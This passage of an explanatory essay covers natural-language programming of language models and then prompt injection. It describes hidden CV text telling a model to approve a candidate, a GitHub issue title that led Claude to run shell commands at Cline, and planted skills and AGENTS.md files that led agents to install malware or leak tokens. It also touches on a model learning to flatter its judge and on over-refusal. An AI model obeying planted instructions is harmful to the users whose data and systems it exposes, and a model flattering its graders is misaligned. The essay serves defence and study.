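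|---|---|---|
| Following the order of the statements | The main model, which also keeps notes in a file | Exact rules, but only the model enforces them |
| Starting the research sessions | Ordinary software, after a tool call | Exact |
| Finding facts and writing the article | Models in separate sessions | Varies from run to run |
| Storing the findings | Real files | Exact, even if the findings are wrong |
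| Stopping after three passes | The main model, by counting | An exact rule, but only the model enforces it |
| "The draft meets publication standards" | The main model's judgement | No exact meaning |

The program doesn't define publication standards. The specification's general advice is to interpret the intent, keep going when unsure and stop if progress is no longer meaningful. The loop can therefore end with a draft that is still not good enough, and the program will carry on as if it were. By contrast, after an ordinary loop such as `while x > 1`, x is 1 or less when the next line runs.

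The rules also make the condition hard to judge. To save space, the main model is supposed to track where results are stored without reading them in full. If it follows this rule, it has to judge the draft from the writer's own summary.

The program also has a bug, which appears in the README's version as well. Every `session` starts fresh, and the writer receives only the research, so on the second pass a strict interpreter would start a writer without the first draft. A model might well pass the draft along anyway, since the README lets it adapt the context as needed. This would be helpful, but it means that the program's behavior depends on how literally the model interprets it.

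### Is a faithful simulation an implementation?

The OpenProse specification argues that a language model simulates any system described to it in detail, and that a simulation with enough fidelity is an implementation. It adds that the difference between simulating a virtual machine and being one "collapses" once the machine starts real sessions and produces real files.

The claim about fidelity is right. If a model carries out every statement in the right order, it has executed the program, just as the Java virtual machine, which is also software that imitates a processor, executes Java programs.

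But real sessions and files don't show that the model followed the program. A model that skipped the market research or asked for a fourth draft would also produce real files. With OpenProse, the model runs real commands but may run the wrong ones, whereas in the terminal sessions of 2022 no command ran, though the output often looked right.

One could test this by replacing the vague condition with `repeat 3`, running the program many times and comparing the logged tool calls with those the program requires. A good model would probably pass on a program this short, but longer programs are harder. The specification includes an example block that splits a task into parts and calls itself on each part, down through five levels. If every split makes three parts, the program needs 485 sessions: 121 to split the work, 243 to handle the smallest pieces and 121 to combine the results. A model that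 starts the right session 99.9% of the time would complete such a run without a mistake only about 62% of the time. OpenProse has the model record its place in a file, which should help, but the model could also make mistakes when writing that file.

The README calls a long AI session a Turing-complete, or universal, computer. That claim doesn't show that the model follows OpenProse programs correctly, just as it wouldn't for any other agent that can run ordinary code.

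OpenProse can still be useful without perfect fidelity. In *Genie Lessons from Genie Sessions*, the programmer Kent Beck describes using it to build a service that reports the tides, weather and moonrise before a walk on the coast. The service took a few minutes to build, and it worked. However, OpenProse sponsored the session, and one success is little evidence of reliability. Beck is also writing a conventional virtual machine, which he estimates is 1,000 times as fast as OpenProse, though each OpenProse instruction does far more. According to the README, OpenProse is beta software that people should not yet use for critical work.

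### How prompts differ from code

| | Ordinary program | Plain prompt | OpenProse program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A parser accepts or rejects it | Any text is valid | Has a grammar, but a model does the checking |
| Meaning | The language's rules fix it | Depends on the model and the surrounding text | The specification fixes the structure but not the conditions |
| Repeatability | Usually the same result from the same input and state | Results can vary | The order should repeat, but the sessions' results vary |
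| Errors | Often a message that names the line | Often a plausible wrong answer | Error handling and retries, if the model notices the failure |
| Composition | Functions with defined inputs and outputs | Combined prompts can interfere with each other | Imports and named inputs and outputs |
| Portability | Compilers and virtual machines handle most differences | May need rewriting for another model | Runs in several agents, but accepts only Claude model names |

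In *LLMON*, Hind, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with ordinary programs on twelve qualities and gave prompts a "no" on every one. This is too harsh. For example, they liken collaborating on a prompt to collaborating on a binary file, whose changes nobody can read line by line. But Huang and colleagues traced 750,898 skill revisions and could match changed lines to particular parts of the instructions. Developers also divide long prompts into smaller ones, although one developer told Liang and colleagues that two changes that worked well separately had produced terrible results together.

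Hind and colleagues make a stronger case about syntax and errors. OpenProse's language reference lists many mistakes that count as errors, such as using an undefined variable, but a model has to find them. Overall, a program is valid if a "blank agent" that has read only the execution specification would find it self-evident. A program could pass this test with one model and fail it with another.

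In ordinary code, a comment after `#` is a note for human readers and has no effect. In OpenProse, a comment such as `# the market research is optional` could change what a program does, even though the language reference says that comments have no effect and that compilation removes them. The compiler is a model that reads the comments in order to remove them, and a user can also run a program without compiling it.

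### Changing the wording

Small changes to a prompt or a model can have effects that are hard to predict. Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, who had written a median of ten prompt programs. One wanted explanations of code that a sixth grader could follow, but the explanations were too long. Adding to the prompt that sixth graders don't like reading made them shorter. Others found that adding requirements made the model stop following earlier ones. For another developer, a minor update to the model "broke almost everything", and the team had to rewrite many prompts.

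The developers also disagreed about which prompting techniques work. Some included examples to improve the results, while others avoided examples because the model copied them too closely. Even experienced developers struggled to predict what a model would do. Interviews cannot show how often such problems occur, and models have improved since 2024.

*Imprompt* (Wu, Yang and Murali, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison by giving models the same short tasks in ordinary English and as a structured prompt with labels for conditions, steps and output. With the structured prompt and no restrictions on its output, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 46.2% at labelling parts of speech and from 77.8% to 11.1% at adding formatting tags to paragraphs, but rose from 44.4% to 66.7% at extracting items from text.

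These tests had only 13 to 18 cases each and used a small model, and the two versions differed by much more than a few words. Still, both were meant to describe the same task. If two versions of an ordinary program gave such different results, at least one would have a bug, but here the two descriptions could both be correct.

### Dijkstra's objection

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming in natural language. He considered the strictness of formal languages an advantage rather than a burden, because a few simple rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that is easy to write in English without noticing. Liang and colleagues quote his suspicion that machines programmed in our native tongues would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

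When Beck raised this objection, Dan Barrett, one of OpenProse's founders, replied that people can find the limits of prose only by trying it, and that many would have predicted nothing would work. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such programs are impossible, but it does not address Dijkstra's point about nonsense. The bug in the article-writing program illustrates that point, because "improve it" sounds sensible until one checks what the writer has been given to improve.

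A better reply is that some tasks have no formal specification. Nobody can write an exact rule for whether an article is good enough to publish, so a programmer who insists on one has to leave the task to a person or test something simpler, such as the word count. But this justifies English only for the parts of a program that need judgement. It is easy to specify exactly whether two sessions run together or one after the other, and OpenProse's makers agree with Dijkstra here. They say in their README that a model shouldn't have to guess the order of execution, so the language has `parallel` and `loop`.

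### Adding types and probabilities

Wu and colleagues' language, Imprompt, restricts what a model can answer by using types. A type specifies what kind of value a variable can hold. For example, a programmer can ask the model whether a new work is highly transformative, a question in copyright law, and give the answer the type `Bool`. Software then blocks every token that would not lead to "true" or "false". If the programmer forgets the type and uses the answer in an `if` statement, the type checker reports an error before the model runs.

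Types control the form of an answer but not whether it makes sense. Wu and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks what day of the week it is and requires a `Bool`. The checker accepts this, and the model has to answer "true" or "false".

They also wrote two compilers. One turns the whole program into a single prompt, so the model must follow the branches and loops itself. The other uses ordinary software to store the variables, choose the branch and send the model one question at a time. The same program can give different results under the two compilers, so Wu and colleagues conclude that each compiler in effect defines its own meaning for the language.

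They tested both on 276 yes-or-no questions about US tax law:

| Model | Plain English | Single prompt | One question at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 49.3% | 54.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 58.3% |

None of these scores is good, since random guessing would get 50%, and most of the differences are small. But the step-by-step version scored higher than the single prompt for all three models and used about a quarter as many tokens. On 67 shorter tasks, it raised Phi's accuracy from 38.8% to 79.1% but lowered Gemma's from 74.6% to 70.1%. Gemma's loss came entirely from the paragraph-formatting task. These small models are a poor guide to how well a frontier model would follow a program in a single prompt.

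Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026), in *PPDL*, took the variation between runs as their starting point. In their language, a program's meaning is a probability distribution over its possible answers. The software runs the program several times, and a statement called `factor` adjusts each run's score according to some check. If w is e raised to the power of a run's score, the probability of an answer v is:

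P(v) = (sum of w for runs that gave v) / (sum of w for all runs)

The exact meaning is the limit of this as the number of runs approaches infinity, but Mandel and colleagues mostly used five.

In their example, a model is run five times to write a function for the nth centered hexagonal number, the tenth of which is 271. Three runs produced 1 + 3n(n + 1), which gives 331 for the tenth number. Another produced a different formula that also gives 331. Only one produced the correct formula, 1 + 3n(n − 1). A majority vote would have picked a wrong answer, but the two checks gave the correct one a probability of 0.99988. In one check, a model judged the written plan, and in the other, an ordinary tool looked for errors and warnings in the code. The prompt also contained the value 271, so running each function would have exposed the wrong formulas.

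The method depends on good checks. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, weighting five runs raised the accuracy of IBM's granite4-small from 69.7% to 80.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, it lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 20.8% to 8.0%. In both cases, a main check was the same model's assessment of its own output.

The language did better on 244 problems for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so a model could not get a wrong proof accepted by sounding convincing. With a limit of a million tokens per problem, a single run that kept repairing its proof solved an average of 72.7 problems. Forty parallel runs solved 87.7 within the same limit, and 95.0 when the software also dropped weak attempts partway and copied stronger ones.

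PPDL gives a prompt program an exact mathematical meaning in the form of a distribution, but that distribution changes with the model that runs the program.

### Turning skills into ordinary programs

In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to take as much work as possible away from the model. An agent that uses a skill every day rereads the same instructions and replans the same steps each time. In their tests, a request typically took 14 model calls, many of which only composed a command or copied a value from one step to the next.

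Their first attempt had a model compile the skill and a request into programs before doing the task. Including the tokens used for compiling, 58 of 84 tasks took more tokens than they did with ordinary use of the skill. The compiler had to guess details such as file locations and data formats. On 32 tasks, a program visibly failed and the model had to recover. On another ten, a program returned a wrong answer without an error.

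SkillCache, the improved system, does the task once in the ordinary way and records every command and result. A model then converts the record into a "capsule" of programs and written steps. It removes unproductive steps, combines mechanical steps into programs, and turns details of the request, such as a file name, into variables. Steps that need judgement stay in English. Before saving the capsule, software checks that the parts fit together and replays the programs in a fresh sandbox. If they fail, the model gets up to three attempts, and then SkillCache uses a written procedure instead.

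When the request comes up again, ordinary software runs the programs in order and passes values between them. It calls the model only for a missing value, a written step or a failed program. If a program fails, the model does that step itself and the rest of the capsule continues as before. This happened in 11 of 481 runs.

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in tokens used | −81% | −74% |
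| Change in time taken | −72% | −69% |
| Average score without a capsule | 0.538 | 0.692 |
| Average score with a capsule | 0.546 | 0.690 |
| Reuses needed to repay the cost of compiling | 1.1 | 1.5 |

These results cover 87 tasks, each repeated with the same request, which is the easiest case for a saved program. The scores hardly changed because a capsule generally does as well as the run it came from. The compiler has no access to the scores, so it can preserve a run's mistakes in the capsule.

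The share of capsules that contained only programs, with no written steps for the model, was 68% with Sonnet and 51% with Opus. Much of what people had written in these skills was therefore ordinary programming in English, at least for a particular request. The model still made about three calls per task, to do things such as fill in file names and reply to the user.

Ni and colleagues also had the models run the same capsules themselves, calling each program in turn, much as a model does in OpenProse. Scores were about the same as when software ran the plan. This suggests that strong models can follow a fairly short plan, which is encouraging for OpenProse. But running the plan in software used 26% fewer tokens than having Sonnet run it, and 21% fewer than having Opus run it.

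The capsules were more portable than most prompts. When three open-weight models used capsules from Opus, their average scores rose by 0.16 to 0.25, close to Opus's own, and they used 72% to 81% fewer tokens. The weaker models no longer had to work out the procedure, and the programs ran the same way whichever model started them.

The team tested how changes to a request affect the results by rewording some requests, renaming files in others, and changing the data or a setting in the rest. On the reworded requests, Sonnet scored 0.81 with the skill alone and 0.96 with a capsule. This doesn't prove that capsules protect against changes in wording, because the capsules came from successful runs, while the model with only the skill had to start again. On requests with new data or settings, it scored 0.81 with the skill alone and 0.83 with a capsule.

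Three of Sonnet's capsules gave wrong answers on the changed requests because the compiler had written a value from the original request into the program instead of making it a variable. The replay could not catch this because it also used the original request. Replaying each capsule on a second request, with different values and a known answer, would catch many such mistakes.

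## A hidden line in a job application: data that acts as an instruction

A model that follows procedures written in English may also follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in the text it reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text to their CV, perhaps in white letters on a white page, instructing the model to approve them for interview. The recruiter can't see the text, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV.

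The recruiter's software joins its own instructions and the CV into one prompt. With the hidden line described rather than written out, the prompt might look like this:

```
Score from 0 to 10 how well this CV meets our requirements.
Requirements: three years of bookkeeping, fluent French.
CV: Sam Reed. Bookkeeper at a bakery, 2025 to 2026.
Some French.
[a sentence instructing the reader to approve this candidate]
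```

The recruiter wrote the first two lines and the candidate wrote the rest. The label "CV:" seems to mark the boundary, but it is also text, and a candidate could type a label too. The first and last lines are both instructions about the same CV, and nothing in the prompt determines which one the model should follow. A person would know that candidates can't approve their own applications, but the model has to infer this from the text and may get it wrong.

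### How databases solved a similar problem

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A website might look up a user by pasting a name into a query:

`select * from users where username = 'sam'`

The quotation marks show where the name starts and stops. If someone called O'Brien signs in, the apostrophe ends the name after the O, and the database treats the rest as SQL, which only causes an error. But in an attack called SQL injection, someone chooses the text after the apostrophe so that it forms a valid command, such as one that deletes the whole table.

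The remedy is a parameterized query, as Willison (2022) explains in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*:

`select * from users where username = ?`

The software sends the query with a question mark as a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database determines what the query does before it fills in the name, so it can only treat whatever the user types as a name to look up.

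A prompt has no placeholder like SQL's question mark. A developer can add a sentence telling the model to treat the CV as data, but that sentence is also just text, and the hidden line can contradict it. Willison wanted OpenAI to accept instructions and data as two separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted them separately, and that instructions in its data field still worked. Putting the data in quotation marks also failed. In SQL, only a few characters can end a piece of data, so software can neutralize them, but in English almost any sentence can be an instruction. By April 2023, Willison thought a parameterized prompt would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on existing models.

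### From a private report to planted web pages

According to *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), Jon Cefalu of the company Preamble was the first to report the flaw to OpenAI, in May 2022. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. The report stayed private until September 22, when Preamble published *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).

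By then the flaw was public. On September 11, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was supposed to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to write a mocking phrase instead. GPT-3 wrote the phrase, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain such a trick. The next day Willison named the problem prompt injection, after SQL injection. Later that week, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

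In all these cases, the attacker wrote to the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can instead put instructions in text the model will read, which they called indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and it followed instructions on the page that the user couldn't see. Greshake and colleagues also warned about assistants that read and send email. A message could instruct the assistant to forward it to other people, whose assistants would do the same, spreading it like a computer worm. Greshake and colleagues compared processing text from outside sources to executing arbitrary code.

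### A confusable deputy

In 2023 the NCSC suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix as complete as the parameterized query, and he thinks there may never be one. A database treats instructions and data differently, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

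David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that has more privileges than the person asking and can be tricked into using them on that person's behalf. Suppose a billing program can write to every file on a computer, and a user asks it to save an invoice over the payroll file. The usual fix is for the program to check whether that user may change the file. A language model is harder to fix because its output doesn't show whose request it is carrying out. If the recruiter's model writes "approve", the reason could be the candidate's experience or the hidden line. He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

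He advises limiting the damage a successful attack can do, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is too great. He likes a simple rule from an exchange on social media that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule is sensible but very restrictive. Taken strictly, it would rule out relying on the recruiter's model for the score, since candidates have no right to score themselves. The Record notes that the rule's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

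The history of SQL injection is a reason to take the warning seriously. The attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. They led to breaches at companies including Sony Pictures and LinkedIn. Companies are now adding language models to their products as quickly as websites once adopted SQL.

### Does predicting the next token rule out a fix?

The NCSC's conclusion may be right, but next-token prediction is a weak argument for it, because the phrase describes what a model outputs and does not limit how the network treats its input. A network could permanently mark every token from the CV, use the mark to decide what those tokens may influence, and still write its answer one token at a time. A model could also learn some separation between instructions and data during training. If it trains on examples in which a model consistently ignores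 commands inside documents, ignoring them is the most probable continuation.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, locate the problem more exactly. They prove that nobody can guarantee perfect protection if trusted and untrusted text pass through the same network and nothing enforces a separation between them. One step of the proof concerns how well any method could tell, from the network's internal numbers, whether a piece of text was trusted. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

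½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text look identical inside the network and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best method of telling them apart is wrong 1% of the time. Some overlap is certain at the input, because the word "approve" becomes the same list of numbers whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. In later layers, the surrounding words change those numbers, and Pant and colleagues assume rather than prove that some overlap remains. They cite successful attacks as evidence, which is reasonable for today's models but doesn't show what future ones could do. The theorem concerns guarantees and doesn't estimate how often an attack will work.

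The theorem does not cover networks that process trusted and untrusted text separately, networks that block untrusted text from certain computations, or systems in which outside software decides which actions are allowed. All of these can still use next-token prediction. Ordinary computers are an encouraging precedent. They also keep code and data in the same memory, and attackers used to exploit this by sending a program oversized input that spilled past its allotted memory and ran as code. Engineers responded with several layers of protection, including hardware that blocks code from running in memory marked as data, but this took about three decades.

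However, the recruiter wants the CV to affect the score, so the software can't block all of its influence. A strict separation could stop a CV from making the model send an email, but it is much harder to let the candidate's experience raise the score while preventing the hidden line from doing so.

### Marking the data inside the network

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) tests models by putting an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model that separates the two well carries out the unrelated instruction only when it is among the instructions. None of the tested models did well.

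A follow-up paper, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), built a mark for data into the network. The surrounding software keeps track of which text is data and changes the list of numbers that represents each data token. It rotates each pair of numbers by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). A candidate can't forge or remove this mark by typing anything in a CV. The team then trained the models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

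Separation scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. On the second benchmark, the rate for Mistral 7B fell from 33.4% to 9.6%, while the rate for Llama 2 7B hardly changed. The models were small and were tested on single exchanges rather than long sessions.

With the rotation, a simple classifier could tell data from instructions perfectly from the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Yet 41.3% of the attacks on the second benchmark worked, compared with 43.3% without the rotation. The model often followed the planted instructions even though it had the information needed to recognize them as data, so marking data helps only if the model has also learned to use the mark.

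Commercial chat models already get a weaker kind of mark. The provider controls special tokens that label text as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers to identify the source of a text from a model's internal state. When a passage had one label but was written in the style of another source, the internal state mostly matched the style rather than the label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate ranged from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

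Models can be trained or built to separate instructions from data to some degree, and developers now train them to give some sources priority over others. But none of these results comes close to the certainty of a parameterized query. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls separating instructions from data a key research problem, "if attainable".

### An issue title at Cline

If the recruiter's model can only write scores, a successful attack produces a wrong score. The consequences are much worse when the model can call tools, and David C advises developers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. An agent with a real shell can delete every file, whereas a command to do so deleted nothing in the simulated terminals of 2022.

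In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, gave Claude this kind of access to sort incoming issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue. The software pasted its title straight into the prompt, and Claude could run shell commands. *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes tests on a copy of the project in which Claude Opus 4.5 followed an instruction in the title every time. An attacker could use this to tamper with files that Cline's nightly release process reused, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

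Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, got no reply to several messages, and published it on February 9. Cline removed the issue sorter within 30 minutes. But when it replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On February 17, someone used that credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform. The Hacker News (2026), citing the security company StepSecurity, reported that the altered version was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads.

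OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Saoud Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company's own account, reports no malicious code and no stolen user data. The consequences were therefore fairly mild: unwanted software on users' machines, new credentials, and an audit of every release since December. The attacker could have published something far worse. Rizwan concludes that giving a shell to a model that reads untrusted input in this setting is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

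The attacker may have got the credential through prompt injection, but this isn't certain. Khan only presumes that whoever published the altered version exploited the flaw he found. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) supports his presumption by tracing the break-in to a particular issue whose title contained an instruction.

### Files that agents are meant to obey

An attacker can also write a skill, a folder of instructions that agents load for a particular task. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers put more than 300 malicious skills on a single marketplace. The instructions had the agent download and run a program, supposedly as part of the setup. The program collected passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and the keys used to log in to other computers.

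Estimates of how common such skills are vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a count of more than 800 on the ClawHub registry, about 20% of its contents. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed only 157 in a collection of 98,380, or 0.16%, with one attacker responsible for more than half of the activity. The second count probably missed some because it included only confirmed cases, but a few large campaigns can also add many malicious skills to one registry and few to others. The number of victims is even less clear. In another campaign, attackers copied existing skills, waited for people to install them, and then added instructions to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million installs, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, but that figure includes repeated installs, and nobody knows how many people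 lost anything.

In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents instructions about a project. This one, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines, was in the Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without asking. It contained an instruction for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package, but Forever's software stopped the installation. In the company's tests, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there.

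The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which was harder to fool. Claude Code followed the file about half the time. When it did, it sent its requests, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. The researchers could then take over the user's account.

A CV should never contain instructions for the recruiter's model, but the skills and AGENTS.md files in these cases are supposed to contain instructions. Even a perfect equivalent of the parameterized query would not have helped, because the software would have treated the file as instructions. The agent also needs to know who wrote the file and whether the user chose to trust that person.

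### How far the comparison with malicious code goes

The comparison works well for how these attacks spread and what they steal. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from public repositories and concluded that most were ordinary software supply-chain attacks in a new form. Many of the same defences also work. An agent running in a sandbox that contains no passwords cannot leak any, whether the attacker wrote Python or English. One tool runs a suspicious skill in a sandbox and monitors which files it reads and what it sends out. Help Net Security reports that the tool caught 87% of real malicious skills, including disguised ones that most scanners missed.

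Operating systems ask for the user's approval before running a program downloaded from the internet, but not before opening a text file. There may also be no bug to fix, since Forever's researchers say Codex was working as designed when it followed AGENTS.md. Their findings also appear in TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. A filter that blocks known phrases is little use either, because an attacker can reword the instruction.

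Whether a model follows a planted instruction also depends on how the instruction is presented. A processor runs a valid instruction regardless of how suspicious it looks, but Codex refused a short request to install the package and usually obeyed when the request was part of a long, dull document. *MalSkillBench* found that attackers present credential theft in malicious skills as "authentication setup". Such a cover story may work on one model and fail on another.

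Greshake and colleagues were therefore right that outside text can take control of a model, but the control is less reliable than "arbitrary code" suggests. That unreliability matters less to an attacker than to a programmer. A program that works half the time is nearly useless, but a planted file with an independent 50% chance of working on each of five computers has about a 97% chance of working on at least one.

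## Teaching models whose instructions to follow

Developers set up a product by writing English in the system prompt, and users direct it by typing more English below. Attackers who plant instructions in a CV or a downloaded file also reach the model through the text it reads. A model that ignored every instruction would be immune to prompt injection, but it couldn't do what developers and users ask. AI companies therefore train models to rank the sources of their instructions and to follow the more trusted source when two conflict.

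### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed such a ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They started by treating a language model as an operating system for AI products. On a real computer, the core of the operating system runs in kernel mode, which has access to everything, and ordinary programs run with fewer privileges. In the language models of the time, they wrote, every instruction ran as if in kernel mode. They ranked system messages first, then the user's messages, and put text from tools, including web pages, last. OpenAI later added a level for developers, and its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool.

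Suppose a bicycle shop runs an assistant that can read the shop's website and send email. Three sources supply instructions:

| Source | Text | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Help our customers. Never offer discounts. | Follow both instructions |
| User's message | Answer in Spanish. When do you open on Sunday? Also, give me 20% off a helmet. | Answer the question in Spanish and decline the discount |
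| Web page | The opening hours, then a customer review containing an instruction to email this conversation to an outside address | Use the hours and ignore the instruction |

The user ranks below the shop, but the model should still answer in Spanish because that doesn't conflict with anything the shop wrote. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. The request for a discount and the instruction in the review are both misaligned.

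Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, write the ranking as a rule. The model starts with every possible response and works down from the most trusted source, keeping only the responses that each source would accept:

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if at least one response is left; otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

C_i is the set of responses that satisfy source i, and B_i is the set still allowed after source i. No response can both refuse all discounts and give 20% off, so the rule drops the request for a discount. The rule has to work on one instruction at a time, or it would drop the request for Spanish too.

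The email is harder to handle because neither the shop nor the user mentioned email. The model could answer in Spanish, refuse the discount and also send the conversation to a stranger without breaking any higher instruction. Taken literally, the rule would require it to send the email. Ranking the instructions resolves conflicts between them, but an attacker can often ask for something that nobody thought to forbid. Wallace and colleagues therefore treated every instruction that turned up during browsing or tool use as misaligned, even if it was merely unrelated to the task.

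### Making the training examples

Wallace and colleagues made training examples for both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they had a model split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and put the parts at different levels. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they usually trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. To produce attacks on web browsing, they trained another model to write text that would mislead the first when inserted into search results. One attack it wrote was a polite request to include a link to a particular website.

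GPT-3.5 Turbo became much harder to attack after this training, even with kinds of attack that were not in the training examples. Describing the ranking in the system prompt, without the training, worked far less well. But the trained model also more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks.

OpenAI's newer method uses reinforcement learning. Each task in IH-Challenge starts with a simple rule from a trusted source, such as a ban on a certain word or an order to keep a PIN secret. An attacking model then writes a message from a less trusted source to make the model being trained break the rule. The attacker can test drafts on the current version of that model and revise them, so the attacks get harder to resist as the model improves.

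A short Python program decides whether the model followed the rule. This avoids the Qwen team's problem, where the model in training learned to flatter the language model that judged it. The rules are easy to follow, so a failure usually means that the model obeyed the wrong source, not that the task was too hard. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential. The model fails these tasks if it refuses.

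Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Share of ordinary chats in which its answer beat that of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |

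The gain on prompt injection is impressive because none of the training tasks involved an agent reading email or web pages. The paper describes the loss of ability as minimal. That is fair for science and mathematics, where scores held steady, but the drop in ordinary chat is large enough for users to notice.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, looked for gaps in such training data. In the sets from OpenAI and Nvidia, a restriction conflicts with a task or with another restriction, but two tasks never conflict. The team made 9,544 examples of conflicts between tasks. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap capital and small letters in the system message. The model should wrap the user's message in tags without following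 it. Ordinary code can compute both the right response and the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues describe the trusted text as a function and the untrusted text as its argument. Parameterized queries, which prevent SQL injection, have the same structure, but here the model only learns to keep the two apart, and nothing enforces the separation.

They measured the result with a ratio that they call conflict resistance:

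conflict resistance = score with a conflicting instruction / score without one

Training on these puzzles raised the average score on four benchmarks with quite different tasks by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. In one benchmark, an agent had to analyse a code repository whose README contained an installation command. The original Qwen model tried to run the command, while the trained version summarized the repository and asked before installing anything. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points.

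In a few categories, models also trained on Nvidia's examples scored over 100%, meaning they did better with a conflicting instruction than without one. Chen and colleagues regard this as a sign of excessive caution. Both models were small, and the team did not test them against attackers who study the defence.

### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Training needs a target policy, and both companies publish theirs. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, last revised on October 29, 2026. Its central part, the chain of command, assigns an authority level to every rule and instruction. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) lists five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that only the Spec itself can contain root-level instructions. A user can explicitly waive a user-level rule, and even hints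 from the context can override a guideline.

Mowshowitz found that the October revision hardly changed the chain of command, but it made manipulation by third parties one of three named sources of risk. The treatment of outside text dates from the first Spec in 2024. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the default, under which quoted text, attached files and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. This default covers the bicycle shop's email because instructions in the review have no authority, even when nothing forbids the requested action.

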